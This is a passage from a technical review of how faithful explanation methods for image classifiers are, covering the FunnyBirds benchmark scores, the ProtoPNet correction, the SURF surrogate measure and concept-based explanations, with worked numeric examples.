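reference importance of part p = f(x) − f(x without p)
```

Measuring each part's importance by removing it alone treats the parts as if they acted separately, which Hesse and colleagues acknowledge may not be true of a real network. Suppose a network gives a species a logit of 8 if the bird has the right beak, the right tail or both, and 0 if it has neither. When a bird has both, removing either one leaves the logit at 8, so each has a reference importance of 0, even though removing both lowers the logit to 0. A saliency map that marks the beak and the tail would correctly show what the network uses, but it would not match the reference.

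FunnyBirds allows a lot of this kind of redundancy because it uses only 50 species out of 2,592 possible combinations of parts. Any four parts identify the species more than nine times out of ten, so a good network can usually still identify a bird with one part removed. As a result, the reference often ranks parts by logit changes that don't alter the predicted species.

### The two interface functions

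An interface function converts explanations from different methods into a common format. Hesse and colleagues use two such functions. PI gives the importance of each part, and P gives the set of parts that are important according to the explanation.

For a saliency map, PI adds up the pixel values inside each part, after widening the part's outline slightly to include its edges. P contains every part whose sum exceeds a given share of the map's total. Hesse and colleagues chose this threshold to best balance missing important parts against marking unimportant ones. LIME's binary maps give a P but no PI.

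Adding up pixel values favours large parts. If the eyes cover 50 pixels with a value of 0.8 each, their total is 40. Wings that cover 2,000 pixels with a value of 0.1 each total 200, so they rank first. A sum makes sense for Integrated Gradients, whose values are shares of the class score, but not for RISE, whose values are average probabilities. However, the results don't show a consistent penalty for RISE, since it has the best correctness score of any saliency map on one of the three main networks.

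### The three measures

Suppose a network gives a bird's species a logit of 10, and a saliency map has 100 points in total. The points not listed in the table are on the body and the background.

| Part | Drop in logit when removed | Map's points on the part |
|---|---|---|
| Tail | 4 | 25 |
| Wings | 3 | 30 |
| Beak | 2 | 10 |
| Feet | 1 | 4 |
| Eyes | 0 | 1 |

With a threshold of 8%, the important parts according to the map are the tail, wings and beak. The completeness score combines four checks on this set:

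- **Sufficient parts.** If the tail and wings are enough to identify the species, what share of them does the set contain? Here the answer is 1.
- **Preservation.** Does the network give the same label when only the parts in the set remain?
- **Deletion.** Does the label change when those parts are removed?
- **Distractibility.** What share of the unimportant things does the set leave out? A part or background object is unimportant if removing it lowers the logit by less than 5%. If the eyes and three background objects are unimportant and the set includes one of them, the score is 0.75.

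Completeness is the average of the distractibility score and the mean of the first three checks. An explanation that marks everything passes the first three checks but gets 0 for distractibility, so its completeness is 0.5.

Correctness compares the order of the parts in the explanation with their order in the reference, using Spearman's rank correlation ρ:

```
ρ = 1 − 6 Σ d² / ( n (n² − 1) )
correctness = ½ + ½ × (average ρ over all test pictures)
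```

Here n is the number of parts and d is the difference between a part's two ranks. In the example, the map puts the wings ahead of the tail, so two parts are off by one rank each and Σ d² is 2. With five parts, ρ is 1 − 12/120 = 0.9 and the correctness score is 0.95. The scale starts at 0 for a completely reversed order, so an uninformative explanation gets about 0.5:

| Order of the five parts in the explanation | ρ | Correctness |
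|---|---|---|
| Same as the reference | 1 | 1 |
| Top two swapped | 0.9 | 0.95 |
| Top part right, other four in random order | 0.5 on average | 0.75 |
| Random | 0 on average | 0.5 |
| Reversed | −1 | 0 |

Swapping the feet and the eyes also lowers the score by 0.05, even though neither has much effect on the network's output. The score depends only on the order of the importances, so a map that gave the tail 1,000 points and the wings 999 would get a perfect score if it ordered the parts correctly.

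Contrastivity measures whether explanations for different species mark different parts. Hesse and colleagues choose two other species that each share exactly two parts with the bird in the picture. Suppose the first shares its tail and beak and the second shares its wings and feet. The tail and beak should get more importance in the explanation for the first species than in the one for the second, and the wings and feet should get less. The score is the fraction of these comparisons that are correct, with ties counted as wrong, and guessing gives 0.5.

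### Results for 24 combinations

Hesse and colleagues tested 24 combinations of a network and an explanation method. The table shows eight of them, with the average of the three measures in the last column. BagNet is a network that scores small patches of the picture separately and adds up these scores, which also serve as its explanation. Chefer LRP is a version of layer-wise relevance propagation for vision transformers such as ViT-B.

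| Network | Method | Completeness | Correctness | Contrastivity | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BagNet | Its own | 0.93 | 0.76 | 0.99 | 0.90 |
| ViT-B | Chefer LRP | 0.90 | 0.74 | 0.95 | 0.86 |
| VGG16 | Grad-CAM | 0.91 | 0.75 | 0.93 | 0.86 |
| VGG16 | Integrated Gradients | 0.95 | 0.67 | 0.92 | 0.85 |
| ResNet-50 | Integrated Gradients | 0.86 | 0.59 | 0.98 | 0.81 |
| ViT-B | RISE | 0.78 | 0.79 | 0.75 | 0.77 |
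| ResNet-50 | Grad-CAM | 0.74 | 0.55 | 0.78 | 0.69 |
| ResNet-50 | RISE | 0.70 | 0.56 | 0.61 | 0.62 |

Correctness was weak throughout. Scores for 20 combinations ranged from 0.51 to 0.79 and averaged 0.65, which corresponds to a rank correlation of only 0.30. These figures exclude LIME, which has no correctness score, and ProtoPNet, whose published score was wrong. The five saliency methods with a score on the standard ResNet-50 ranged from 0.53 to 0.59, barely better than a random order. Integrated Gradients still had a contrastivity of 0.98 on that network, so its maps distinguished the parts that mattered for different species even though they ranked the importance of those parts poorly.

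Hesse and colleagues suggest that the methods may find the important areas but fail to convey how important each one is, or that a saliency map may be too simple a summary of what the network does. BagNet is some evidence for the second reason, because it adds up separate patches and had the highest mean, but its correctness was still only 0.76. Another possible reason is that the reference treats the parts as separate, in which case the benchmark causes some of the disagreement.

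The scores also depend heavily on the network. Grad-CAM averaged 0.86 on VGG16 and 0.69 on ResNet-50. Input×Gradient, which multiplies each pixel's gradient by its value, scored slightly higher than RISE on ResNet-50 (0.64 against 0.62) but lower on ViT-B (0.57 against 0.77). A ranking of methods on one network is therefore a poor guide to their ranking on another. The randomness of training matters less. In six tests, Hesse and colleagues trained a second network of the same type, and the mean score changed by at most 0.039.

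### The ProtoPNet correction

ProtoPNet is a network that compares patches of a picture with prototypes, which are patches from the training pictures. Its explanations take the form "this part looks like that one". Of the methods in the original benchmark, it is the closest to a concept-based explanation, with prototypes serving as unnamed concepts.

It got the lowest correctness score, 0.24, well below the 0.5 of an uninformative explanation. This score corresponds to a rank correlation of −0.52, so it tended to rank the parts in reverse. Opłatek, Rymarczyk and Zieliński (2024), in *Revisiting FunnyBirds evaluation framework for prototypical parts networks*, traced this to an error in the benchmark's code. With the error fixed, the same network scored 0.75.

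Opłatek and colleagues originally set out to question the conversion for ProtoPNet. Hesse and colleagues draw a box around the region that matches each prototype and give the whole box one value, the similarity multiplied by the prototype's weight for the species. Each part gets the values of the boxes that cover it. But ProtoPNet computes similarity separately for each location in the image, and a box can be much larger than the area that matches well. In one example, the box covered almost the whole bird and gave the eyes an importance of 333, while the similarity map gave them 0.

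They therefore replaced the boxes with a weighted sum of the similarity maps, using the same weights. The table gives the results from their erratum.

| Measure | Original code, boxes | Error fixed, boxes | Error fixed, similarity maps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sufficient parts | 0.93 | 0.93 | 0.89 |
| Preservation | 0.91 | 0.91 | 0.84 |
| Deletion | 0.92 | 0.93 | 0.89 |
| Distractibility | 0.58 | 0.58 | 0.61 |
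| Correctness | 0.24 | 0.75 | 0.83 |
| Contrastivity | 0.46 | 0.56 | 0.64 |

Among the combinations in the original benchmark, ProtoPNet's correctness rose from last place to joint fourth with the correction, then to first with the new conversion, which uses similarity maps. The network and its predictions were the same in all three columns.

The erratum attributes 0.51 of the rise to the error in the code and 0.08 to the conversion. Opłatek and colleagues' conference paper, which relied on a reimplementation, had credited the similarity maps with nearly the whole rise. An increase of 0.08 is still larger than most of the gaps between methods on ResNet-50.

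Scores on three of the completeness checks fell when similarity maps replaced boxes, because a large box adds extra parts to the important set, which makes it easier to include all the sufficient parts and to preserve the label. Distractibility rose slightly, so overall completeness fell only from 0.75 to 0.74. Opłatek and colleagues argue that similarity maps are the fairer choice because they are closer to what the network computes and to the format of other methods' maps. This is convincing for a test of faithfulness, but if users see only the boxes, the scores for boxes better describe the explanation they get.

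Neither conversion checks whether a patch resembles its prototype. Hesse and colleagues tested this separately on 1,000 patches, and only 510 contained a bird part that was also in the prototype. Of all the patches, 26.3% contained no bird part and 18.5% contained four or five. Oversized boxes may account for some of this. Still, an explanation with a high correctness score can be misleading, because a region can have the right importance even if "this looks like that" is false.

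In *Tell me why*, Turbé, Bjelogrlic and colleagues (2025) use a conversion similar to that of Opłatek and colleagues to test newer prototype networks, including their own ProtoFM, which learns prototypes on top of a large pretrained network. ProtoFM's mean score of 0.92 is higher than that of any of the 24 original combinations, the best of which was BagNet with 0.90. ProtoFM scored only 0.65 on a separate measure of whether each prototype represents the same one of the five parts across images.

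PIP-Net, another prototype network, did better on that measure but scored 0 for contrastivity. Turbé and colleagues conclude that its prototypes often fail to mark the features that distinguish the species. Guessing would score 0.5 and ties count as wrong, so a score of exactly 0 may mean that its explanations gave the parts equal importance for both species. In either case, the prototypes were consistent but did not show what distinguished the species.

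Converting a long explanation can also make it look more informative than it is for a user. ProtoViT, a third network, used an average of 504 prototypes with non-zero importance on FunnyBirds. Turbé and colleagues note that most displays show only three or four. If the conversion adds up all 504, the score includes hundreds of prototypes that users usually don't see.

### ConEx's scores

Elisha and colleagues tested ConEx on FunnyBirds with the ResNet-50 that Hesse and colleagues had trained. They compared ConEx's heatmap with the five saliency methods that had done best in their other tests. AblationCAM is another method related to Grad-CAM.

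| Method | Completeness | Correctness | Contrastivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| ConEx | 0.78 | 0.64 | 0.92 |
| IIA | 0.74 | 0.59 | 0.88 |
| AblationCAM | 0.76 | 0.61 | 0.83 |
| Score-CAM | 0.72 | 0.57 | 0.85 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.70 | 0.56 | 0.68 |
| RISE | 0.68 | 0.54 | 0.63 |

ConEx came first on all three measures, but its leads are small. Its correctness is 0.03 above AblationCAM's. When Hesse and colleagues enlarged the test set from 500 to 2,500 pictures, the correctness of Integrated Gradients on this type of network changed by about the same amount. ConEx's correctness score of 0.64 corresponds to a rank correlation of only 0.28.

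Integrated Gradients is missing from the comparison. In the original benchmark it scored 0.86, 0.59 and 0.98 on ResNet-50, so it beats ConEx on completeness and contrastivity, and its mean is 0.81 against ConEx's 0.78. These figures may not be fully comparable, since Grad-CAM's contrastivity was 0.78 in the original study and 0.68 in this one. If Integrated Gradients' scores fell by as much as Grad-CAM's, it would still lead on completeness but not on contrastivity. Integrated Gradients did poorly on insertion in the ImageNet tests, perhaps partly because its maps are speckled. FunnyBirds adds up the pixels within each part, which smooths out the speckle.

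ConEx had an advantage over the saliency methods because Elisha and colleagues gave it the benchmark's five parts as its concepts. It didn't have to find useful units such as the beak itself, or risk splitting one part into several concepts. It also had no concepts for background objects such as trees, so it could mark the background only by mislabeling it as part of a bird. This probably helped its completeness, because the distractibility score penalizes marking background objects, and any points on the background change each part's share of the total.

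The advantage in correctness needs a different explanation, because the benchmark converts every map using the exact outlines of the parts, and erasing a saliency map outside those outlines would not change its correctness. ConEx blacks out the region of each concept and uses the drop in the class probability as that concept's weight. With the five parts as its concepts, these weights are close to the reference importances. The main differences are that ConEx blacks out a region it has located itself instead of redrawing the bird, and measures the probability instead of the logit. A fair control would be an occlusion method that blacks out the same five parts, but Elisha and colleagues didn't include one.

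ConEx's correctness of 0.64 is surprisingly low for a method that comes so close to measuring the reference directly. The conversion may be part of the reason. Suppose ConEx gives the beak a weight of 0.6 and the wings 0.2, but the wings are larger, so their concept map sums to 50 and the beak's to 10. Multiplied by the weights, the beak gets 6 points and the wings get 10. The heatmap then ranks the wings first, even though ConEx gave the beak the larger weight. Using the weights as the part importances would avoid this, but Elisha and colleagues scored only the heatmap.

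### Concepts that aren't parts

A colour or texture can't be removed from a bird the way a beak can. If a network recognises a hooked yellow beak only by its colour, an explanation that names "yellow" gets the same scores as one that names "hooked", because both count as importance for the beak. Hesse and colleagues tried giving the parts textures, but left the textures out because the networks learned to ignore them and the results barely changed.

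An experimenter could instead change one property and keep the others fixed. *Navigating Neural Space* (2022) introduces a version of FunnyBirds with ten species, each defined by one combination of part, shape and colour, such as a yellow beak of a certain shape. Other features are random, so a network has to use the defining combination. To remove a concept, the researchers replace it with another, for example by giving the yellow beak a different shape. They use pairs of pictures from before and after the change to find the concept's true direction in the network's activations, and can then check concept vectors against it.

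The same pairs could supply reference importances. If changing the beak's colour lowers the logit by 4 and changing its shape has no effect, colour should get an importance of 4 and shape 0. This test would favour concept explanations, because a saliency map can't separate the colour from the shape when both occupy the same pixels.

Gallée, Xiong and colleagues (2025), in *FunnyNodules*, apply a similar idea to medical images. They draw abstract lung nodules with six attributes: roundness, spikes, edge sharpness, size, brightness and internal structure. A known rule turns the attributes into a diagnosis from 1 to 5. To measure what an attribute does to a network's prediction, they redraw each nodule with that attribute at its highest and lowest values while keeping everything else the same:

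```
Δ(a) = average of [ f(x with a at its maximum) − f(x with a at its minimum) ]
```

For spikes, one network's prediction changed by 1.628, while the rule gave 1.4. A faithful explanation of that network should therefore be closer to 1.628, even though 1.4 is the medically "correct" answer in this artificial dataset. Gallée and colleagues also provide a mask for each attribute, so the dataset could be used to test maps. But they assume that the whole nodule is the relevant region for both size and brightness, so a map that marks it can't show which of the two mattered.

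One of their rules also breaks the assumption that features act separately. Going from round to oval adds 4 points to the score used for the diagnosis if the nodule has no internal structure, and subtracts 4 if it does. If half the nodules have internal structure, the average effect of roundness is 0, although it matters in every nodule. A class-wide list with one number per concept therefore can't give roundness the right importance, though an explanation of a single prediction still can for that nodule.

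## SURF: testing whether concepts reproduce the model's output

FunnyBirds and FunnyNodules avoid unfamiliar pictures by redrawing the image, which only works for drawn datasets. With photographs, researchers can instead change the activations in a hidden layer. A concept is a direction in those activations, so they can remove one without editing pixels. Kumar and Ahuja consider even this unreliable. Their measure, SURF (Surrogate Faithfulness), leaves the activations unchanged and checks whether the concepts and their importances are enough to calculate the model's output. Its main error is in logits, a unit that many saliency maps also use, so SURF could in principle put both kinds of explanation on one scale.

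### Deleting concepts from the activations

Fel and colleagues (2023) treat concept importance as a saliency map over concepts. Methods such as ICE express an image's activations as amounts of concepts, so any saliency method can run on those amounts instead of on pixels. For example, Integrated Gradients gradually increases the amounts from zero, and RISE hides random sets of concepts. Fel and colleagues derived seven new importance measures this way.

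They also adapted the deletion and insertion tests to concepts. In C-Deletion, they set the concept amounts to zero one by one, from most to least important, and record the output. C-Insertion starts with all the amounts at zero and restores them. CRAFT's own evaluation also sets concepts to zero and tracks the class logit.

In the zebra example, the amounts of stripes and grass are both 2, and their weights are 3 and 1. Deleting stripes and then grass takes the logit from 8 to 2 to 0, which gives an area of 3. The opposite order takes it from 8 to 6 to 0 and gives an area of 5, so the test detects the wrong ranking. But the area of 3 can't be compared with the 2.25 that the correct saliency map got from pixel deletion. Both explanations are exact, and the scores differ only because one test removes two concepts and the other removes four patches.

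In the last layer before the logits, each concept adds its own contribution to the class logit, so the best deletion order is from the largest contribution to the smallest. Fel and colleagues prove that Integrated Gradients, RISE, occlusion and gradient times input all rank concepts in this order. All four therefore get the best possible C-Deletion score, so the metric cannot distinguish them. Earlier layers of a ResNet-50 have no such guarantee, and the eight methods they tested generally scored worse there.

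A third test, C-μFidelity, removes random sets of concepts and correlates the output with the total importance of the removed concepts. The correlation depends on more than the ranking, but it stays the same if every importance is multiplied by ten. So none of the three tests can check whether "stripes 6" means that stripes contribute six points to the logit.

Li, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Readability and Faithfulness of Concept-based Explanations*, change the activations h in two ways:

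```
small addition:  h′ = h + ε v                      (ε close to zero)
ablation:        h′ = h − ( (v · h) / (v · v) ) v
```

One perturbation adds a small amount of the concept vector v, as TCAV does. The other, ablation, removes everything that lies along v. The change in the output is then measured using the training loss, the logit of the true class, the logit of the predicted class or the whole output distribution. Two perturbations and four measures give eight combinations, one of which was left out because it was too slow.

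Most of their experiments were on Pythia-70M, a small language model, but the formulas apply to image classifiers too. To test the measures, they used 100 concepts from single neurons and 100 from a sparse autoencoder. A good measure should rank the concepts similarly on different batches of data. The measure that combined small additions with training loss fell below their minimum for consistency, so they dropped it. The remaining measures had an average rank correlation with each other of about 0.5. With the rank correlation they used, this means two measures ordered about three-quarters of concept pairs the same way. That is a weak basis for choosing a method, because the choice of measure could often reverse the result.

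Li and colleagues also treat a concept as more faithful the more it changes the output, which confuses faithfulness with importance. If ablating stripes lowers the zebra logit by 6 and ablating grass lowers it by 2, an explanation that scores them 6 and 2 is right about both, although stripes matter more.

### Two objections to deletion

Kumar and Ahuja argue that it is unclear how to delete a concept. The replacement value has to remove the concept completely without affecting any other. To delete a concept, ACE paints its pixels grey, MCD fills them in, and CDISCO, which finds concepts by singular value decomposition, sets some of the network's weights to zero.

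The choice matters in a hidden layer too. Suppose a method finds the stripes direction (1, 0) correctly, but its grass vector is (0.6, 0.8) because most of its pictures of grass also had zebras in them. The average activations (2, 2) are 0.5 times the stripes vector plus 2.5 times the grass vector. Setting the amount of stripes to zero, as CRAFT does, lowers the logit by 1.5. Ablating stripes with the formula of Li and colleagues lowers it by 6, which makes stripes look four times as important even though the network, picture and concept are the same.

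Their other objection is that ablation can produce off-distribution inputs, whether it alters activations or removes parts of an image. In the same example, ablating grass leaves activations of (0.32, −0.24), but many networks, including ResNet-50, never produce negative numbers in that layer. Kumar and Ahuja cite a study by Slack and others that exploited this weakness in saliency methods. The study changed how a model behaved on unrealistic inputs, so that the explanations hid the model's reliance on features it shouldn't use.

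This second objection is weaker in the last layer than in earlier ones. From there to the logits, the network only computes weighted sums, which behave the same way for unusual activations as for ordinary ones. Kumar and Ahuja take their evidence from research on saliency methods, where the altered input passes through the whole network, but their own measure works only in the last layer. How to delete a concept remains ambiguous in every layer.

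One partial solution is to replace a concept's amount with a value from another real picture instead of zero. Vanian, Doumanoglou and Zarpalas (2026), in *Why Fake?*, did this with a network that classifies faces as real or deepfake. They wrote its activations as a neutral base plus 16 concepts, then combined the base from one picture with the concept amounts from another:

```
new activations = base(picture A) + Σ_k ( amount of concept k in picture B ) × s_k
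```

Here s_k is the vector of concept k. The network gave the new activations the same label as picture B in 87.34% of cases.

Each amount now comes from a real picture, but the combination may still be unrealistic. The base is an artificial point at which every concept is exactly at its detection threshold. The 87% figure is also less impressive than it seems, because about 78% of the test pictures were fake, so two pictures drawn at random would have the same label about 66% of the time without any swap. Vanian and colleagues swapped all 16 concepts at once, so the test measures how much of the decision the concepts account for together, but not whether the importance given to any one concept is right. They could test that by swapping one concept at a time, using its values from many real pictures.

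Adding or removing chosen concepts also corrected the predictions for 99.8% of misclassified pictures. This shows that the concepts can steer the network, but it is weaker evidence that the network relied on them when it made the original mistakes.

### The SURF formula

The general faithfulness formula leaves open which surrogate and which error to use. Kumar and Ahuja set three requirements:

- The surrogate should be as simple as possible, because it stands for the calculation a person would do to get from the explanation to the prediction.
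- It should use every part of the explanation, including the importances.
- The error should cover all classes, not just the predicted or correct one.

They argue that two earlier measures fail all three. The one in the ICE paper rebuilds the activations from the concepts and runs the network's last layer on the result. The one from ConceptSHAP, a method that looks for concepts that preserve the network's accuracy, trains a small extra network to rebuild the activations. Neither measure uses the importances, so a user could see completely wrong importances next to a perfect faithfulness score.

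SURF uses the linear surrogate, with one importance for each concept and class:

```
ŷ_i = Σ_k α_ik × c_ik
```

Here c_ik is the amount of concept k in the picture, α_ik is its importance for class i, and ŷ_i is the predicted logit. The network's last layer does the same kind of calculation, measuring how far the activations point in a direction learned for the class and multiplying the result by a fixed number. Both calculations end by adding a constant for each class, which makes no difference here.

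SURF then calculates two errors:

```
logit error       = average over pictures and classes of | y_i − ŷ_i |
probability error = average over pictures of ½ × Σ_i | p_i − p̂_i |
```

The probability error runs from 0 to 1 and is the share of probability that the surrogate assigns to different classes than the model does. If the model gives zebra 0.9 and horse 0.1, and the surrogate gives them 0.6 and 0.4, the error is 0.3. Kumar and Ahuja use both errors because the logit error averages over so many classes that the predicted one has little effect, while unlikely classes barely affect the probability error.

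### Random explanations

Nobody knows how faithful most explanations are, so Kumar and Ahuja tested the measures on explanations whose order of faithfulness they knew in advance. They fine-tuned a ResNet-50 on Caltech-101, a collection of photographs in 101 classes. For the perfect explanation, they took each class's direction and importance from the network's last layer. They then made a second explanation by replacing the importances with random numbers, and a third by replacing the directions as well. The table shows the probability error, averaged over ten runs.

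| Measure | Perfect explanation | Random importances | Everything random |
|---|---|---|---|
| ICE's measure | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.882 |
| ConceptSHAP's measure | 0.865 | 0.865 | 0.125 |
| SURF | 0.000 | 0.862 | 0.883 |

ICE's measure gave random importances a perfect score, and ConceptSHAP's measure scored random concepts much better than the true ones. With the random concepts, ConceptSHAP predicted the same label as the model 97.6% of the time, but its average logit error was 168, compared with 1.97 for the perfect explanation. A trained surrogate can therefore get the label right even when its logits are far off. ConceptSHAP's poor result for the perfect explanation must come from the extra network, since the explanation contained everything needed to calculate the output.

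The check is strong evidence against the two older measures but weaker evidence for SURF. Kumar and Ahuja built the perfect explanation from the last layer, so SURF's surrogate performs the same calculation as that layer and was certain to have zero error. The check also omits partly correct explanations, such as one with the right concepts but slightly wrong importances, and these are the cases where a measure has to be useful in practice.

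SURF also hardly distinguished between the two random cases. The surrogate chose the model's label for 97.5% of the pictures with random importances and for 1.3% with everything random, but the probability error only rose from 0.862 to 0.883.

One likely reason is that SURF is very sensitive to the size of the importances. Suppose the model gives a picture a logit of 8 for the right class and 0 for each of the other 100 classes, so the right class has a probability of 0.97. If every importance is half of what it should be, the surrogate's logit for that class is 4 and its probability is 0.35. The error is then 0.61, even though the surrogate still predicts the right class and every concept has the correct share of the total importance.

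### Seven methods compared

Kumar and Ahuja then used SURF to compare seven concept methods on the same network, with five concepts per class. HU-MCD extends MCD and finds its concepts in image segments.

| Method | Probability error | Logit error | Same label as the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse autoencoder | 0.195 | 1.04 | 99.2% |
| HU-MCD | 0.384 | 1.97 | 99.7% |
| MCD | 0.426 | 2.60 | 99.4% |
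| ICE | 0.628 | 3.33 | 98.9% |
| CRAFT | 0.878 | 3.19 | 90.6% |
| ConceptSHAP | 0.882 | 3.28 | 6.3% |
| CDISCO | 0.932 | 3.40 | 0.2% |

They conclude that none of the methods is faithful. Even the sparse autoencoder puts almost a fifth of the probability on the wrong classes.

The random explanation's logit error of 3.17 is a useful baseline. A surrogate that predicted 0 for everything would probably score about the same, since the random explanation's error for the correct class was about as large as the logit itself. ICE, CRAFT, ConceptSHAP and CDISCO all did slightly worse than this baseline. But ICE and CRAFT usually predicted the same label as the model, which a random explanation almost never does, so they captured something that the logit error doesn't measure.

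The sparse autoencoder also had the lowest probability error on two other networks. On InceptionV3, its error was 0.226, against 0.327 for MCD. On VGG11, its error was 0.567, barely lower than ICE's 0.616, and it matched the model's label on only 62.4% of pictures, against 93.7% for ICE. On a network that predicts facial attributes, such as whether someone wears glasses, MCD had the lowest logit error, 2.83 against 3.16 for the autoencoder.

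A network that estimates people's ages is easier to interpret because it has a single output in years. The autoencoder's surrogate differed from the network by 3.67 years on average, and CDISCO's by 32.6. The network's estimates differed from people's true ages by 5.14 years. The other five methods couldn't run on this network or task.

Adding more concepts didn't always help. MCD and HU-MCD improved steadily and then levelled off, while ICE, CRAFT, ConceptSHAP and CDISCO improved only slightly or got worse on at least one of the two errors. HU-MCD beat MCD only when both had few concepts, although HU-MCD's developers had claimed, based on a deletion test, that it was more faithful in general.

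### Why the errors are so large

Kumar and Ahuja blame the way most methods find their concepts. Five of the seven look for each class's concepts only in pictures of that class. SURF then applies every class's concepts to every picture. To predict the zebra logit for a photograph of a chair, it describes the chair with concepts from zebra pictures, which fit the chair badly. MCD and HU-MCD suffer less because each of their concepts covers several directions and so captures more of the activations. The sparse autoencoder avoids the problem by learning one set of concepts for all classes. The set has 505 concepts, and five can be active at a time. But shared concepts aren't enough by themselves, because ConceptSHAP has them too and did almost as badly as CDISCO.

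Their other reason is that most of the methods don't try to account for the whole logit. ICE, MCD and HU-MCD do, but only with a leftover term that people can't interpret. Kumar and Ahuja set this term to zero for MCD and HU-MCD, which is fair because users don't see it.

Scoring the concepts on other classes is harder to justify. For each picture, the surrogate predicts 101 logits, and only one of them uses concepts from the picture's own class. About 99% of the logit error for these methods therefore comes from applying concepts to pictures they weren't made for. Suppose a network lowers the zebra logit when it detects wood. Zebra photographs rarely show wood, so a method that sees only those photographs won't find this effect. Its explanation may be accurate for every zebra and still predict far too high a zebra logit for a striped wooden deckchair. This is a fault if the explanation is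 meant to describe how the network treats the class in general, but not if a user only wants to know why the network recognised a particular zebra. Reporting the errors separately for a picture's own class and for the other classes would show which kind of error a method makes.

SURF's sensitivity to scale raises another problem because CRAFT measures importance as a share of the variation in the output. If the amounts of stripes and grass in the zebra picture vary independently between zero and their full values, stripes account for 90% of the variation in the logit and grass for 10%. These shares are correct, but SURF uses them as multipliers, so it predicts 0.9 × 2 + 0.1 × 2 = 2 instead of 8. For MCD, Kumar and Ahuja used the weights of the last layer to calculate importances that would work as multipliers. This difference may explain some of the gap between CRAFT and MCD.

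Kumar and Ahuja could test this by fitting one multiplier for each method on the training pictures before calculating the errors. Their rule against learned parameters excludes this, but a single number would hardly make the surrogate harder to follow. With five concepts for each of 101 classes, the surrogate already multiplies 505 pairs of numbers to predict the logits for one picture, which is too many to keep track of mentally.

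The other main limit is that SURF works only on the last layer, where the network turns its final activations into logits. ACE and TCAV can use earlier layers, where a weighted sum of concepts can't be expected to reproduce the output because the network still has much more processing to do. SURF also doesn't test how the network got from pixels to activations, so an explanation can have an error of zero even if its "stripes" direction responds to fences.

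### Good predictions from meaningless concepts

The perfect explanation in the randomisation check has only one concept per class, which is the direction the network uses for that class. For a zebra, this explanation amounts to "this is a zebra because it looks like a zebra". Its error is zero, but nobody would learn anything from it. Kumar and Ahuja therefore recommend using SURF together with a separate test of whether people can understand the concepts.

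Random concepts can also have zero error if there are enough of them and their importances are right. In the zebra network, the directions (0.6, 0.8) and (0.8, −0.6) mix stripes and grass in ways that have no meaning. The picture contains 2.8 of the first and 0.4 of the second. With importances of 2.6 and 1.8, the predicted logit is 2.6 × 2.8 + 1.8 × 0.4 = 8, and the prediction is exact for every other picture too.

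Schmalwasser, Blunk and colleagues (2026), in *On the Faithfulness of Post-Hoc Concept Bottleneck Models*, show that this happens in practice. A post-hoc concept bottleneck model keeps most of an existing network, calculates scores for named concepts from its activations, and feeds those scores to a newly trained classifier. On CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in 100 classes, models with real concepts were only slightly more accurate than models that used the same number of random directions instead. The researchers explain this with a simplified case in which the activations vary in only m directions. Scores for m random concepts are then almost always enough to recover the activations completely, and a trained classifier can learn to do so.

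They then tested concepts without a trained classifier, which can compensate for faulty concepts. Instead, they used a fixed rule that gives the right class whenever the concepts are right. Each picture contained one simple object, such as a red striped square, and the class depended on the object's shape, colour and texture.

| How the model learned its concepts | Accuracy, trained classifier | Accuracy, fixed rule |
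|---|---|---|
| Labelled pictures from the task itself | 100% | 100% |
| Abstract patterns showing the same concepts | 100% | 21% |
| Labels from Grounding DINO, an object detector | 100% | 4% |

Guessing would give about 3%. The trained classifier had hidden almost complete failure, which supports Kumar and Ahuja's decision not to train their surrogate.

Schmalwasser and colleagues use a different definition of faithfulness. They consider the concept "striped" faithful if its score correctly indicates which objects have stripes. SURF does not use concept names. A direction called "stripes" that responds to grass fails the fixed-rule test, but the wrong name does not affect SURF's error as long as the direction's importance fits what it responds to.

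### Could a saliency map take the test?

Many saliency methods have no surrogate, as Kumar and Ahuja point out, but Integrated Gradients has a natural one. Because of its completeness property, its credits and the baseline's logit add up to the model's output. Doing this for all 101 classes would give a SURF error of practically zero, far better than the sparse autoencoder's 0.195.

That result would mean very little, because the method calculates its credits from the output they are supposed to predict. Any map with a non-zero total, even the zebra map with all its points on an empty patch, would pass if it were rescaled to add up to the right number. Concept explanations could pass in the same way if a method set new importances for each picture. SURF prevents this by fixing the importances on training pictures and then testing them on others.

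Suppose a concept explanation swaps the importances of the zebra network's two concepts, giving 1 to stripes and 3 to grass. For the original picture, where both averages are 2, the surrogate still gives the correct logit, 1 × 2 + 3 × 2 = 8. The mistake shows only on a second picture, where the average is 3 for stripes and 1 for grass. The model's logit is now 3 × 3 + 1 × 1 = 10, but the surrogate predicts 1 × 3 + 3 × 1 = 6.

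The original picture's saliency map, 3, 4, 1, 0, predicts nothing about the second picture, because it scores four patches of one image and the zebra in another may be elsewhere. Computing a new map for the second picture would require its logit or gradients, which would make the test trivial again. Giving the original map the worst possible score would be just as unhelpful, since it is only meant to describe its own picture.

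A saliency map can be used to predict the model's output on altered copies of its own picture, which is how blanking out patches showed that the zebra map was incorrect. This test can't be applied to the concept explanation, because "stripes 6, grass 2" doesn't show how much of either is in each patch. To predict the output for both the second picture and a blanked-out copy of the first, an explanation would need a fixed weight for each concept and its location in the picture.

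## FaCT: dividing one prediction by concept and by place

In the zebra example, a single table shows how many points each concept adds to the logit in each patch. The totals for each patch make up the saliency map, and the totals for each concept are the concept importances.

| Patch | Stripes | Grass | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| 2 | 3 | 1 | 4 |
| 3 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
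| Total | 6 | 2 | 8 |

With the table, both kinds of explanation can be checked in the same unit. A map of 2, 4, 2, 0 puts one of the eight points in the wrong patch, and importances of 5 and 3 give one point to the wrong concept. Both explanations misplace an eighth of the logit, so they are equally accurate on this scale. The scale isn't completely neutral, because a map has far more places to misplace a point than a concept explanation does, but grouping the pixels into regions reduces that difference.

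Real networks rarely provide such a table. ConEx estimates one with its concept maps, then merges them into a single heatmap. For a ResNet-50, ICE gives a table with a row for each grid cell of the last layer, but the table omits the part of the activations that ICE leaves unexplained. Each cell's activations also depend on a much wider area of the picture than the patch at the cell's position, and ICE doesn't trace them back to pixels.

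### How FaCT makes the sums exact

Parchami-Araghi and colleagues built FaCT, an image classifier that divides each logit exactly among concepts and each concept exactly among pixels. It combines a sparse autoencoder with B-cos layers.

An ordinary layer multiplies its inputs by weights, adds a constant, and sets negative results to zero. The constant belongs to no input in particular, so it's unclear which one should get the credit for it. A B-cos layer has no constant. Each of its units computes

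```
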